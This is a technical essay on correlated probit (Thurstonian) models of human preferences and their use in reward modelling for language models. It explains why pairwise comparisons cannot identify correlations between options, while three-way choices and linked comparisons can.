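Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so many pairs $(\mu, \Sigma)$ describe the same behaviour. For example, if Thurstone's generous mood lifts both specimens equally, no choice changes. The mood raises both variances and the covariance, and these increases cancel in the formula for a pair.

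Cherapanamjeri and colleagues remove this freedom with three conventions:

$$\sum_i \mu_i = 0, \qquad \Sigma \mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) = n .$$

The first two conditions mean that each utility is measured relative to that person's own average over all the options. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the second condition makes every row of $\Sigma$ sum to zero. The last condition sets the unit by making the average variance equal to 1. Together, the three conditions fix $n + 2$ parameters, which is the number Bunch says an analyst has to fix. For three options, this leaves four of the nine parameters free.

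The convention changes the entries of $\Sigma$. For example, if one blue bus and two red buses all have a variance of 1, and the red buses have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but are independent of the blue bus, then after the conversion the red buses have a correlation of 0.63 with each other and −0.90 with the blue bus. The choice probabilities stay the same. Even three independent options get correlations of −0.5 under this convention. For $n$ such options the correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, so the effect shrinks as the number of options grows. A fitted correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the convention. The variance of the difference between two options is safer to interpret, because only the choice of unit affects it.

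With just three options, describing them as correlated is partly a convention. Three independent buses, with a variance of 1.9 for the blue one and 0.1 for each red one, produce the same choices as the correlated buses above. In both descriptions, people differ a lot about blue against red and very little about one red bus against the other. A correlated model can't always be rewritten as an independent one. Bunch gives a valid three-option model whose independent version would need a variance of −0.4. Rewriting is also much harder with more options, since four options have six pairwise differences and only four variances to account for them.

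Bunch reports that researchers got these conventions wrong in a significant proportion of published applications of the probit model. Some treated every parameter as estimable, and others fixed the right number of parameters but chose the wrong ones. One such faulty normalization appeared in a 1979 textbook, and a later simulation study used it. Bunch advises estimating the distribution of the utility differences first and then converting it to a convenient form.

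### Substitution, personalization and the value of a set

The table shows the effect of correlation in three simple cases. All options have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and unlisted correlations are zero.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Blue bus's share against two red buses with correlation $\rho$ | Chance of preferring B to D after preferring A to C, where A and B have correlation $\rho$ | Expected utility of the better of two options with correlation $\rho$ |
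|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.57 for the two *Kill Bill* films. No pair in their list of the most correlated Netflix films exceeds 0.66, so a correlation of 0.9 better describes near-copies, such as two paraphrases of one answer.

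**Substitution.** The blue bus wins half the time against either red bus alone, whatever the correlation. When all three run, its share is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\!\big((1+\rho)/2\big)}{2\pi} ,$$

because the blue bus's leads over the two red buses have a correlation of $(1+\rho)/2$. If the red buses are independent, adding the second one takes a sixth of all riders from the blue bus and another sixth from the first red bus, just as IIA requires. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it takes 5% of riders from the blue bus and 22% from the first red bus. Only 10% of people then rank the blue bus between the two red ones, compared with a third when all three are independent.

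The blue bus's share approaches one half slowly as the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.99 the share is still 0.484, and halving the remaining gap requires making $1 - \rho$ four times smaller. A developer who wants a hundred paraphrases to count as one answer therefore needs the correlations between them to be extremely close to 1.

**Personalization.** Suppose a person has picked A over C. If A and C are independent, this raises the estimate of the person's utility for A from 0 to 0.56 and lowers the estimate for C by the same amount. The correlation then passes part of this on to B. For jointly Gaussian utilities,

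$$\mathbb{E}[X_B \mid X_A = a] = \mu_B + \frac{\Sigma_{AB}}{\Sigma_{AA}} (a - \mu_A) ,$$

so with a correlation of 0.9 the estimate for B rises by $0.9 \times 0.56 = 0.51$. In a logit it would not move at all. The chance that the person prefers B to an unrelated response D rises from 0.50 to 0.65:

$$P(B \text{ over } D \mid A \text{ over } C) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho/2)}{\pi} .$$

Even if B were a perfect copy of A, the chance of preferring B to D would only be 2/3, because one choice between two options is weak evidence about how much a person likes either. More choices give stronger evidence, so if the person has picked A over nine unrelated responses, the chance of preferring the original B to D is about 0.87.

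These predictions hold only if the person's utilities persist from one choice to the next. Both of Thurstone's causes of correlation, a passing mood and a contrast between neighbours, can disappear before the next judgement. Suppose half of every variance and covariance comes from lasting taste and half from fresh noise at each choice. One choice of A over C then raises the chance of B over D only to 0.57. If all the variance and covariance comes from fresh noise, the chance stays at 0.50.

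**The value of a set.** Sometimes a developer offers several responses and lets the user take one. The expected utility of the user's favourite is then a natural measure of what the set is worth, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call it welfare. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average here has an expected value of zero, and the distance is the absolute value of a Gaussian with variance $2(1-\rho)$, so

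$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}} .$$

Adding an independent option to a single option with a mean of 0 therefore gains 0.56, while adding one with a correlation of 0.9 gains only 0.18. An independent option whose mean is one standard deviation lower gains slightly more, 0.20. So a worse but different response can be a better second suggestion than a near-copy of a good one. A logit can't make this distinction, because in a logit a second response with the same score adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.54 of a standard deviation of the Gumbel shock, even if it repeats the first almost word for word.

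The estimated value of a set depends more on the Gaussian assumption than the choice probabilities do. Multiplying the utilities of one group of people by ten leaves all their choices unchanged but makes their favourites count for ten times as much. On the map of six slices, a person's choices depend on their direction from the centre but not on their distance from it. The model infers the distances by assuming that the cloud is Gaussian, and they cannot be checked directly against any record of choices.

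### Where the Gaussian form fails

*Probit*, a textbook chapter on the model (Train, 2012), treats the normal distribution as the model's one limitation. A normally distributed population has a single peak, with most people near the average and fewer further out. In 1927, Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution across a group of judges, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

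For example, suppose half of a population leans left and half leans right. Each person chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning response on many unrelated subjects and takes their own side's response 90% of the time. Someone who has made one left-leaning choice makes another with probability 0.82. A correlated probit can match this exactly if a person's leanings on any two subjects have a correlation of 0.84. It also correctly predicts 0.89 after two left-leaning choices. After nine in a row, though, the true probability is 0.90, and the probit predicts 0.97. The probit assumes that leanings are Gaussian, so each further left-leaning choice suggests that the person leans further left. In the split population, nine such choices show that the person is almost certainly in the left-leaning half, where everyone chooses the left-leaning response 90% of the time.

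A worse failure can occur when people split into three camps. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In a correlated probit model, a majority prefers $i$ to $j$ exactly when $\mu_i > \mu_j$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. The means can't satisfy $\mu_A > \mu_B > \mu_C > \mu_A$, so the model must get at least one of these majorities wrong.

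The Gaussian's tails can also mislead when everyone agrees on the direction of a preference and differs only in its strength. If the weight that people put on accuracy has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, then under the model 2.3% of them prefer an inaccurate response to an accurate one that is otherwise the same. This may be harmless in an average over the whole population, but it matters more if a developer uses the model to personalize, because a careless annotator can look like someone who prefers inaccurate responses.

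Other limits apply to all random utility models, not only Gaussian ones. None of these models can reproduce the attraction effect (also called the decoy effect) or framing effects, in which the way someone presents a choice changes the answer. Language models are a partial exception, because a reworded response is a different option and can have its own utility. However, the order of the responses on the screen and the wording of the instructions to annotators are not part of the option. An analyst could treat "this response, shown first" and "this response, shown second" as separate options, but 100 responses would then need 20,300 parameters instead of 5,150.

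## Why pairwise comparisons cannot reveal correlations

Most reward-modelling data consist of pairwise comparisons, which are not enough to determine a correlated probit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that for any model $(\mu, \Sigma)$ of $n \ge 3$ options, infinitely many other models give exactly the same probability for every pairwise comparison, so a developer could not tell them apart even with unlimited comparisons. This holds after fixing the origin and scale of the utilities by convention. The theorem assumes that $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$, which means that the only combination of utilities that is the same for everyone is the one fixed by the convention for the origin.

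### Options with equal means

The simplest case is a set of options that people like equally on average. The numerator in the $\Phi$ formula is then zero, so every pair splits 50/50, whatever $\Sigma$ is. Two paraphrases of one answer split 50/50, and so do two answers that appeal to opposite political camps. The comparisons show only that the means are equal, so with ten options, 44 free numbers in $\Sigma$ remain undetermined.

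### Options with different means

When the means differ, each pair's probability says something about the covariances, but there are still too few probabilities. With the conventions of origin and scale in place, the number of free parameters in a correlated probit is

$$\frac{(n-1)(n+2)}{2} - 1 .$$

Comparing $n$ options in pairs gives $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities, one per pair, which is $n-2$ fewer than the model's free parameters. For three options, the model has four free parameters but only three probabilities to determine them, and for 100 options it has 5,048 free parameters and 4,950 probabilities.

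The proof shows where the missing numbers are. Let $s_{ij}$ be the standard deviation of $X_i - X_j$ across people, and let $z_{ij} = \Phi^{-1}(P(i \text{ over } j))$. The $\Phi$ formula then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{z_{ij}} .$$

Knowing the means would therefore be enough to compute every $s_{ij}$, and from those all of $\Sigma$, but the comparisons give only the $z_{ij}$. Changing the means slightly and rescaling each $s_{ij}$ in proportion to its gap leaves every ratio the same. If the change is small enough, the new $s_{ij}$ still correspond to a valid covariance matrix, so a different model fits the comparisons equally well. The data do not determine the relative sizes of the $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring means, which leaves $n-2$ ratios unknown.

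The construction changes slightly when some means are equal. The proof fixes one option's utility at zero as a reference. When two other options have equal means, changing the covariance between them affects only their own comparison, which is 50/50 whatever the covariance. When an option has the same mean as the reference, the construction raises that option's variance and compensates by raising its covariances. The published proof lowers these covariances because of a sign error, but the theorem still holds.

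For example, suppose three responses A, B and C have independent utilities with variance 1 and means 1, 0 and −1. A beats B 76% of the time, B beats C 76% of the time, and A beats C 92% of the time. The table compares this model with two others that have the same three win rates.

| | Gap B–C is half of gap A–B | Gaps are equal (the true model) | Gap B–C is double gap A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.14 |
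| Correlation of A and C | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Correlation of B and C | 0.14 | −0.50 | −0.89 |
| Share choosing A from all three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Share choosing B from all three | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Share choosing C from all three | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Prefer C to A, among those who prefer C to B | 4% | 20% | 31% |

The −0.50 correlations in the middle column come from the convention and describe independent utilities. In the right-hand column, people who like A more than most tend to like B too and to dislike C, which isn't true of this population. The gap between B and C could be anywhere from one third to three times the gap between A and B. Outside that range, no valid covariance matrix fits the win rates.

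So the comparisons leave the means uncertain as well as the correlations. They give the order of the means but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which matter when a developer trains a policy with a penalty for drift. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a more general version of this result, that no method can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences. A logit or an independent probit returns definite gaps only because it assumes how much people's tastes vary.

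*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses a correlated model to rank chatbots and describes the variances $s_{ij}^2$ as unique and identifiable, unlike $\Sigma$. They are unique in the sense that adding a common random term to every utility changes $\Sigma$ but not $s_{ij}$. Win rates alone don't identify them, though. In the table, the same win rates are consistent with $s_{BC}$ being half of $s_{AB}$, equal to it or double it.

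### What pairs can still show

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues conclude that pairwise data are "fundamentally unable to account for correlations". This is right when the means are equal but too strong otherwise. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, three people preferred blue to red, and everyone preferred red to green. Anyone who prefers blue to red must then also prefer blue to green, so blue is the favourite of exactly 60%. In general, any random utility model satisfies

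$$P(i \text{ from } \{i,j,k\}) \ge P(i \text{ over } j) - P(k \text{ over } j) .$$

If $k$ is a slightly worse copy of $j$ and almost everyone notices, the last term is close to zero, so the pairwise shares nearly determine how often people choose $i$ from all three. The pairwise shares do not determine this when $j$ and $k$ are equally good paraphrases, which is the case that matters most for a language model.

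The theorem also assumes that people must choose one option or the other. Suppose annotators can answer "no preference", and do so whenever two utilities are within 0.3 of each other. If the utilities of two responses have equal means and variances of 1, annotators will call the responses a tie 17% of the time when the utilities are independent and 50% when their correlation is 0.9. The tie rate would then reveal the correlation, but only if the threshold is the same for every pair. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes models where the threshold varies with the person or the options compared, so an annotator who often answers "no preference" may just be less willing to choose.

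### What a fitted model reports

Software for fitting a probit to pairwise comparisons will still return a covariance matrix. Maximum likelihood estimation finds parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, but all models with the same pairwise probabilities fit those choices equally well. The optimizer stops at the first of the best-fitting models it reaches, so the matrix it returns depends on its starting guess.

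Sampling error adds to the problem. Suppose ten options have equal means, so each of the 45 pairs should split 50/50. In a finite dataset, the observed shares will be 51%, 48% and so on. An independent model has nine free parameters to fit this noise, while a correlated probit has 53. The correlated probit can fit more of the noise by giving the options slightly different means and unequal $s_{ij}$, and the unequal $s_{ij}$ then look like correlations.

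Cherapanamjeri and colleagues saw both problems when they fitted pairwise probits to choices simulated from known models. The fitted models contained correlations even when the true utilities were uncorrelated. When the true utilities were correlated, the fitted covariances could change noticeably with the starting point of the fit.

Testing the fitted model on new pairwise comparisons won't reveal wrong correlations, because rival models with different correlations all predict pairs equally well. The errors appear when a developer uses the model to predict choices from larger menus or to personalize. A better check is to fit the model from several very different starting points and see whether the correlations agree. Adding a penalty that favours small correlations would make them agree, but the agreement would come from the penalty rather than the data.

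### Comparisons linked to a person

The theorem covers only the share of people who prefer each option in a pair. A dataset that records which person gave each answer contains more information. In the earlier personalization example, a correlation of 0.9 between A and B meant that 65% of the people who preferred A to C also preferred B to D, rather than the half expected with no correlation. An analyst who can link the two answers can observe this 65% and infer the correlation from it.

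Psychometricians have used linked comparisons for decades. Cattelan reviews Thurstonian models for studies in which every person judges every pair, and her main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared six foreign universities. Six universities form fifteen pairs, and the fifteen win rates are too few to determine the nineteen free parameters of a correlated probit. If the analyst keeps each student's answers together, the fifteen two-way choices can form 32,768 patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns carry information about the correlations.

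Many of these models add a separate error to each comparison, so a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cattelan cites a 2003 result by Tsai that identifying such a model takes $n+2$ constraints. Any correlated probit needs the same number, so linked comparisons leave nothing further undetermined. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe their results as the first identifiability guarantees for the correlated probit. That may be true for single, unlinked choices, but psychometricians had worked out the conditions for linked comparisons more than twenty years earlier.

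Two comparisons per person are sufficient to determine $\Sigma$, given enough people and different combinations of comparisons across people. If each person compares A with B and A with C, the analyst can learn how often the same person prefers A both times. If people answer consistently, this is also how often they would choose A from all three. The developer has to keep annotator identifiers and assign comparisons so that the useful combinations occur.

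Linked answers can also help separate lasting taste from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider asking the same person the same question twice. They code the answers as +1 and −1 and measure lasting disagreement, $\tau$, by the covariance between a person's two answers. They show that

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2} .$$

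For example, if two strangers disagree half the time and one person changes their answer 10% of the time when asked again, then $\tau$ is 0.8, out of a maximum of 1 for an evenly split pair. The result assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their lasting taste. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, their taste will look more stable than it is. Repeating one question also doesn't reveal correlations between different options. A developer who wants to personalize therefore also needs the same person's answers to different questions, preferably given on different days so that a passing mood doesn't affect both.

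### The ternary-preference theorem

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They describe each response by a list of known features $\psi$, such as relevance or style, and give each person a vector of weights $\beta$. A person's utility is $\beta^\top \psi$ plus an independent Gumbel shock, so each person chooses by a softmax and the population is a mixture of softmaxes. They study whether the distribution of $\beta$ is identifiable when each person makes one anonymous choice.

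Pairwise comparisons can't show how strongly people with opposite weights feel. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever $\beta$ is. This is another example of the equal-means case, since the average weight is zero. The problem also arises in populations that aren't evenly divided, because any two people with opposite weights together contribute an even split to every comparison, however strong their preferences are.

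Opposing preferences that cancel out in pairwise comparisons no longer cancel when people choose among three options. Suppose responses differ only in detail, with a detailed response scoring 1, an average one 0 and a terse one −1. If half of people put a weight of 3 on detail and the other half put a weight of −3, the detailed and terse responses each get 48% of the choices and the average one gets 5%. If nobody cares about detail, each response gets a third.

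The paper's positive result restates a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It says that best-of-three choices, with one choice per person, identify the distribution of $\beta$ under these conditions:

- The moments of the distribution don't grow too fast, which holds for normal and uniform distributions, among others.
- The features of each option on the menu can take any value in some region around zero.
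- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.

This theorem relies on different assumptions from the result of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who also show that best-of-three choices are sufficient. The correlated probit needs no features, but it requires Gaussian utilities and data on the same options from many people. Chidambaram and colleagues don't need repeated choices among the same responses, and they allow a distribution of any shape, including one with groups of opposed preferences, which a Gaussian fits badly. But they assume that the features explain all the correlation between a person's utilities for different responses. Two paraphrases with identical features still get independent shocks, so some of the red-bus problem remains. The independence condition is reasonable if a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, but doubtful if users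 write their own prompts, because what people ask about is related to what they like.

Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. Their method predicted the choices of the two opposed groups with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on pairs, and with 58% accuracy after training on triples. This fits the theory, but a choice among three options also provides more information than a choice between two, which could explain some of the gain.

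They note that pairs are sufficient if one person answers enough of them, but they consider this impractical because the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features. Learning each individual's weights requires that many comparisons, but learning how weights vary across a population requires far less data from each person, as the psychometric models show.

Features can even make single, unlinked pairs informative if the analyst also assumes that the weights are Gaussian. Suppose the weight on detail has mean $b$ and variance $w$, and the other influences on a comparison add a variance of 1. If one response is more detailed by an amount $d$, it wins with probability

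$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,d}{\sqrt{w d^2 + 1}}\right) .$$

As $d$ grows, the more detailed response's win rate levels off at $\Phi(b/\sqrt{w})$, the share of people who like detail. If it levels off at 84%, the model implies that 16% of people dislike detail. Theorem 3.2, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' result about pairs, doesn't rule out this inference, because the features determine the means here, so an analyst can't shift them freely. But the inference fails when $b$ is zero, and it requires utility to be linear in detail. If people stop noticing extra detail beyond some point, the win rate will level off in the same way even if nobody dislikes detail.

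## How three-way choices reveal them

Choices among three options contain the information about correlations that pairwise shares lack. If the three options have equal means, an analyst can work out the correlations by hand.

### Three options with equal means

Take the blue bus and the two red buses again, and suppose people like all three equally on average, so every pair splits 50/50. As before, $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of $X_i - X_j$ across people. A person's lead of option 2 over option 3 is their lead of 1 over 3 minus their lead of 1 over 2, so

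$$s_{23}^2 = s_{12}^2 + s_{13}^2 - 2 r_1 s_{12} s_{13} ,$$

where $r_1$ is the correlation between option 1's leads over the other two. This is the law of cosines from school geometry. The three standard deviations are the sides of a triangle, and $r_1$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_1$ opposite the side $s_{23}$. With equal means, option 1 is the favourite of a share $P_1 = 1/4 + \arcsin(r_1)/2\pi$ of people. Putting $r_1 = \cos\theta_1$ into this formula gives

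$$\theta_1 = \pi\,(1 - 2P_1) .$$

Each option's share of the choices gives one angle of the triangle, and the angles add up to 180 degrees because the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the blue bus gets a share of 0.4495 and each red bus gets 0.27525. The angles are then about 18.2, 80.9 and 80.9 degrees. By the law of sines, the side between the two red buses is 0.316 times as long as either of the others. If the difference between blue and red has a variance of 2, the difference between the two red buses has a variance of 0.2. These are the variances in the earlier example, where each bus had a variance of 1, the blue bus was independent of the others and the red buses had a correlation of 0.9. The shares don't determine the size of the triangle, which only sets the unit of utility.

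If each bus got a third of the choices, as IIA requires, the triangle would be equilateral. If the red buses were perfect copies, the blue bus would get half, and the angle at the blue bus would be zero.

The method fails when the triangle is flat. Suppose the three responses are terse, average and detailed, and people differ only in how much they like detail, with half liking it and half disliking it. Nobody chooses the average response, whether it is halfway between the other two or almost as detailed as the longest. The angles are 0, 0 and 180 degrees in both cases, so they don't determine the relative lengths of the sides. The assumption that $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$ excludes this case.

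### When the means differ

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that three-way ranking probabilities determine the model for three options with any means. In the proof, they take the map of six slices, one for each ranking, on which the population is a Gaussian cloud. They stretch the map until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The three lines of indifference stay straight and still meet at a point, but the angles between them change. The analyst has to find these angles and the lines' position relative to the cloud from the observed shares.

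The pairwise shares give the position of the cloud's centre. If $i$ wins a share $P(i \text{ over } j)$ of its comparisons with $j$, the centre lies at a signed distance $z_{ij} = \Phi^{-1}(P(i \text{ over } j))$ from the line between them, positive on $i$'s side. In the earlier example, the win rates of 76% for A over B, 76% for B over C and 92% for A over C give distances of 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41.

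The best-of-three shares then give the angles. Option 1 is the favourite when its leads over 2 and 3 are both positive, which has probability

$$P_1 = \Phi_2(z_{12}, z_{13}; r_1) ,$$

where $\Phi_2(a, b; r)$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $r$ fall below $a$ and $b$. As $r$ increases, this probability rises at a rate equal to the height of the two variables' joint density at the point $(a, b)$. The density is positive everywhere, so only one value of $r_1$ can produce the observed share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar lemma, but they choose a region facing away from the centre of the cloud for each pair of lines.

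In the three models that matched these win rates, A's best-of-three share was 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69. These shares correspond to correlations of 0.875, 0.5 and −0.25 between A's lead over B and its lead over C, or angles at A of 29, 60 and 104 degrees. An observed share of 0.73 means the angle at A is 60 degrees. B's share of 0.22 means the angle at B is also 60 degrees, so the triangle is equilateral.

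The lengths of the sides follow from the angles because a person's lead of 1 over 3 is the sum of their leads of 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. In the proof this appears as the identity $c_3 = c_1 + c_2$ between the three directions on the map. It is the same relation that makes the standard deviations the sides of a triangle, so the law of sines again gives their ratios. The gaps between the means are then

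$$\mu_i - \mu_j = z_{ij}\, s_{ij} .$$

In the example, the three sides are equal, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Of the models that fit the pairwise shares, only the true one also fits the best-of-three shares.

### From triples to any number of options

Each triple of options gives a triangle of unknown size. Theorem 4.4 extends the result to any number of options by putting all these triangles on one scale. This is possible because two triples that share two options give triangles that share a side.

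For example, suppose a train is added to the three buses, with the same mean as the buses, a variance of 3 and no dependence on them. When people choose among the blue bus, the first red bus and the train, the train gets 38.5% of the choices and each bus gets 30.7%. The triangle's angles are therefore 41.4 degrees at the train and 69.3 degrees at each bus, so the side between the blue bus and the train is 1.41 times the side between the blue bus and the first red bus. From the triangle for the three buses, the side between the two red buses is 0.316 times the side between the blue bus and the first red bus. A third triple, with the blue bus, the second red bus and the train, gives the only missing length, which is between the second red bus and the train.

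Nobody has yet chosen among the two red buses and the train, but the model predicts that the train will get 46.4% of those choices. If the train's observed share differs from this prediction by more than sampling error can explain, the four utilities cannot be jointly Gaussian.

The same procedure works for $n$ options. Fixing the size of the triangle for options 1, 2 and 3 gives $s_{12}$. This side sets the scale of every triangle that contains options 1 and 2, and those triangles give every $s_{1k}$. Every triangle that contains option 1 then has a known side, so the triangle for options 1, $j$ and $k$ gives $s_{jk}$. For 100 options, the 4,851 triples that contain option 1 are enough to determine the model, and the other 156,849 can be used to test it.

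The proof then converts the $s_{ij}$ into a covariance matrix. Because the rows of $\Sigma$ sum to zero by convention,

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2 , \qquad \Sigma_{ii} = \frac{1}{n}\Big( \sum_j s_{ij}^2 - \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) \Big) ,$$

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - s_{ij}^2 \big) .$$

The analyst then multiplies every entry by the same number to make the trace equal $n$. For the three buses, these formulas give the converted correlations from the earlier example, 0.63 and −0.90. Once the analyst sets the sum of the means to zero, the gaps $z_{ij} s_{ij}$ determine the means in matching units.

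A developer doesn't need menus of four or more options, because a Gaussian distribution has no parameters that involve more than two options at a time. Without the Gaussian assumption, two populations could choose at the same rates from every triple and still differ on larger menus.

### Best-of-three choices and three-way rankings

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say that best-of-three choices are sufficient, but their proof starts from the probabilities of three-way rankings. They obtain these from the formula

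$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \text{ over } k) - P(j \text{ from } \{i,j,k\}) ,$$

where $i \succ j \succ k$ means that a person likes $i$ best and $k$ least. The formula holds because anyone who prefers $j$ to $k$ either likes $j$ best of the three or likes $i$ better still. In the bus example, 50% of people prefer the blue bus to the second red bus and 45% like the blue bus best of all. The remaining 5% must rank the first red bus first, the blue bus second and the second red bus last.

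The first term on the right is a pairwise share, so the proof needs both best-of-three choices and pairwise comparisons. (The paper's definition of a three-way menu allows the same option to appear twice, which would make the menu a pair.) With three options, the model has four free parameters, two for the means and two for the covariances. The table shows how many independent numbers each kind of data provides.

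| Data on three options | Independent numbers | Enough to determine the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 3 | No |
| Best-of-three choices | 2 | No |
| Best-of-three choices and pairwise comparisons | 5 | Yes |
| Three-way rankings | 5 | Yes |

Without pairwise comparisons, an analyst can't tell whether an option does well because it has a higher mean or because the other two are similar. Three buses with equal means and a correlation of 0.9 between the red ones gave shares of 0.4495 for the blue bus and 0.27525 for each red bus. Three independent utilities with a variance of 1 give the same shares if the blue bus's mean is 0.39 higher. Pairwise comparisons would distinguish the two models, because the blue bus beats each red bus 50% of the time in the first and 61% of the time in the second. The triangle calculation needed only best-of-three shares because it assumed equal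 means, and an analyst would need pairwise comparisons to check that assumption.

With four or more options, counting no longer rules out recovering the model's parameters from best-of-three choices alone. Four options have eight independent best-of-three shares and eight free parameters, and five options have 20 shares and 13 parameters. But having at least as many shares as parameters doesn't guarantee that the shares determine the parameters. *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions* (Cheng, Yang and Hsu, 2025) criticises an influential 1979 argument about a related model of questionnaire answers for relying on this kind of counting. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues don't prove that best-of-three choices alone are sufficient for four or more options.

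Best-of-three choices may be a poor way to separate means from variances, even if they are sufficient in principle. Suppose all the options are independent and have equal means and variances. If one option's mean rises slightly, its share rises in every triple that contains it, and the other two options lose equally. A slight rise in its variance has the same effect. So, to a first approximation, best-of-three choices can't distinguish a response that people like slightly more from one that divides them slightly more, however many options there are. Pairwise comparisons can, because a higher mean makes the response win more than half of its comparisons, while a higher variance doesn't.

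A developer could collect the data by showing pairs to some people and triples to others. Both groups must come from the same population, but the developer doesn't need to know who gave which answer, because the formula uses only population shares. Alternatively, each person could rank one triple, which shows that person's preference in each of its three pairs.

How annotators produce the ranking matters if part of the randomness is noise that is redrawn for each choice. Suppose all the randomness is of this kind, and the red buses have a correlation of 0.9. If an annotator picks a favourite from the three buses and then compares the remaining two, the blue bus will come second 28% of the time, although only 10% of true rankings put it there. An analyst who treats these answers as rankings will infer a correlation that is far too low. The analyst can avoid this problem by using only the favourites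 and separately collected pairwise comparisons.

Data from pairwise and three-way choices can also contradict each other. If an option is chosen 50% of the time against one rival but 52% of the time when a third option is added, the formula gives one of the rankings a probability of −2%. Unless sampling error explains it, this increase is the attraction effect.

### Earlier identifiability results

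In the published 2026 version of their paper, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues again claim to give the first identifiability guarantees. Earlier work includes the psychometric results on linked comparisons, as well as work on choices from a single menu and on full rankings.

In the economists' usual setting, everyone chooses from the same menu, such as car, bus and train, and the analyst knows attributes such as each person's travel time and cost. These attributes shift the mean utilities, and the analyst can learn about the covariances from how the choice shares respond. Bunch worked out which parameters the analyst has to fix in this setting. Statistical software has long included the resulting limit on covariance parameters. *The MDC Procedure* in SAS, for example, allows at most $J(J-1)/2 - 1$ of them for $J$ options. The economist Michael Keane showed in 1992 that identification can still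 be fragile in practice unless some attributes affect the utility of only one option.

These results rely on attributes rather than on different menus, so they don't establish what Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove. In their appendix, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say that earlier methods for estimating large probit models cannot recover the correlations properly. The theorem about pairs shows this for methods that use only pairwise shares and no attributes. It doesn't apply to choices from larger menus or to models with informative attributes, so it doesn't undermine the economists' methods.

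The psychologists' results are much closer. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped covariance matrices into classes that can't be distinguished from ranking data, and fully described the classes for two of Thurstone's simpler models, both with independent utilities. Tsai then studied people who judge every pair, in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, state the resulting rule and say that it also applies to rankings. The matrices equivalent to $\Sigma$ are all those of the form

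$$\Sigma' = c\,\Sigma + d\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}d^\top ,$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $d$ is any vector and $\Sigma'$ is a valid covariance matrix. The number $c$ changes the unit, and $d$ changes how the matrix describes utilities without changing any of their differences. If the rows of both matrices sum to zero, $d$ must be zero, and if their traces are equal, $c$ must be 1. So if this rule gives every equivalent matrix, as Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt say, full rankings determine $\Sigma$ uniquely under the conventions of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. The pairwise shares in the rankings then determine the means.

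With three options, a full ranking is a three-way ranking, so this rule already implies Theorem 4.1 for the same data. The claim to have the first identifiability result is therefore too strong.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt's method uses the same quantities as the newer proof. They turn each ranking into yes-or-no answers about whether the first option in each pair ranks above the second. The share of yes answers for each pair gives $z_{ij}$, up to sign. For any two pairs, the frequency of each combination of answers gives a tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between two normal variables estimated from data that show only whether each is above or below a threshold. When the two pairs share an option, this correlation corresponds to an angle on the stretched map. Standard software then finds the means and covariances that best match these numbers.

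Cheng and colleagues credit Almeida and Mouchart (2003) with the first rigorous proof that answers of this kind determine the correlation. Cheng and colleagues generalise the result, but they mistakenly have the probability falling, rather than rising, as the correlation rises. Their conclusion still holds for normal variables, by the density argument above.

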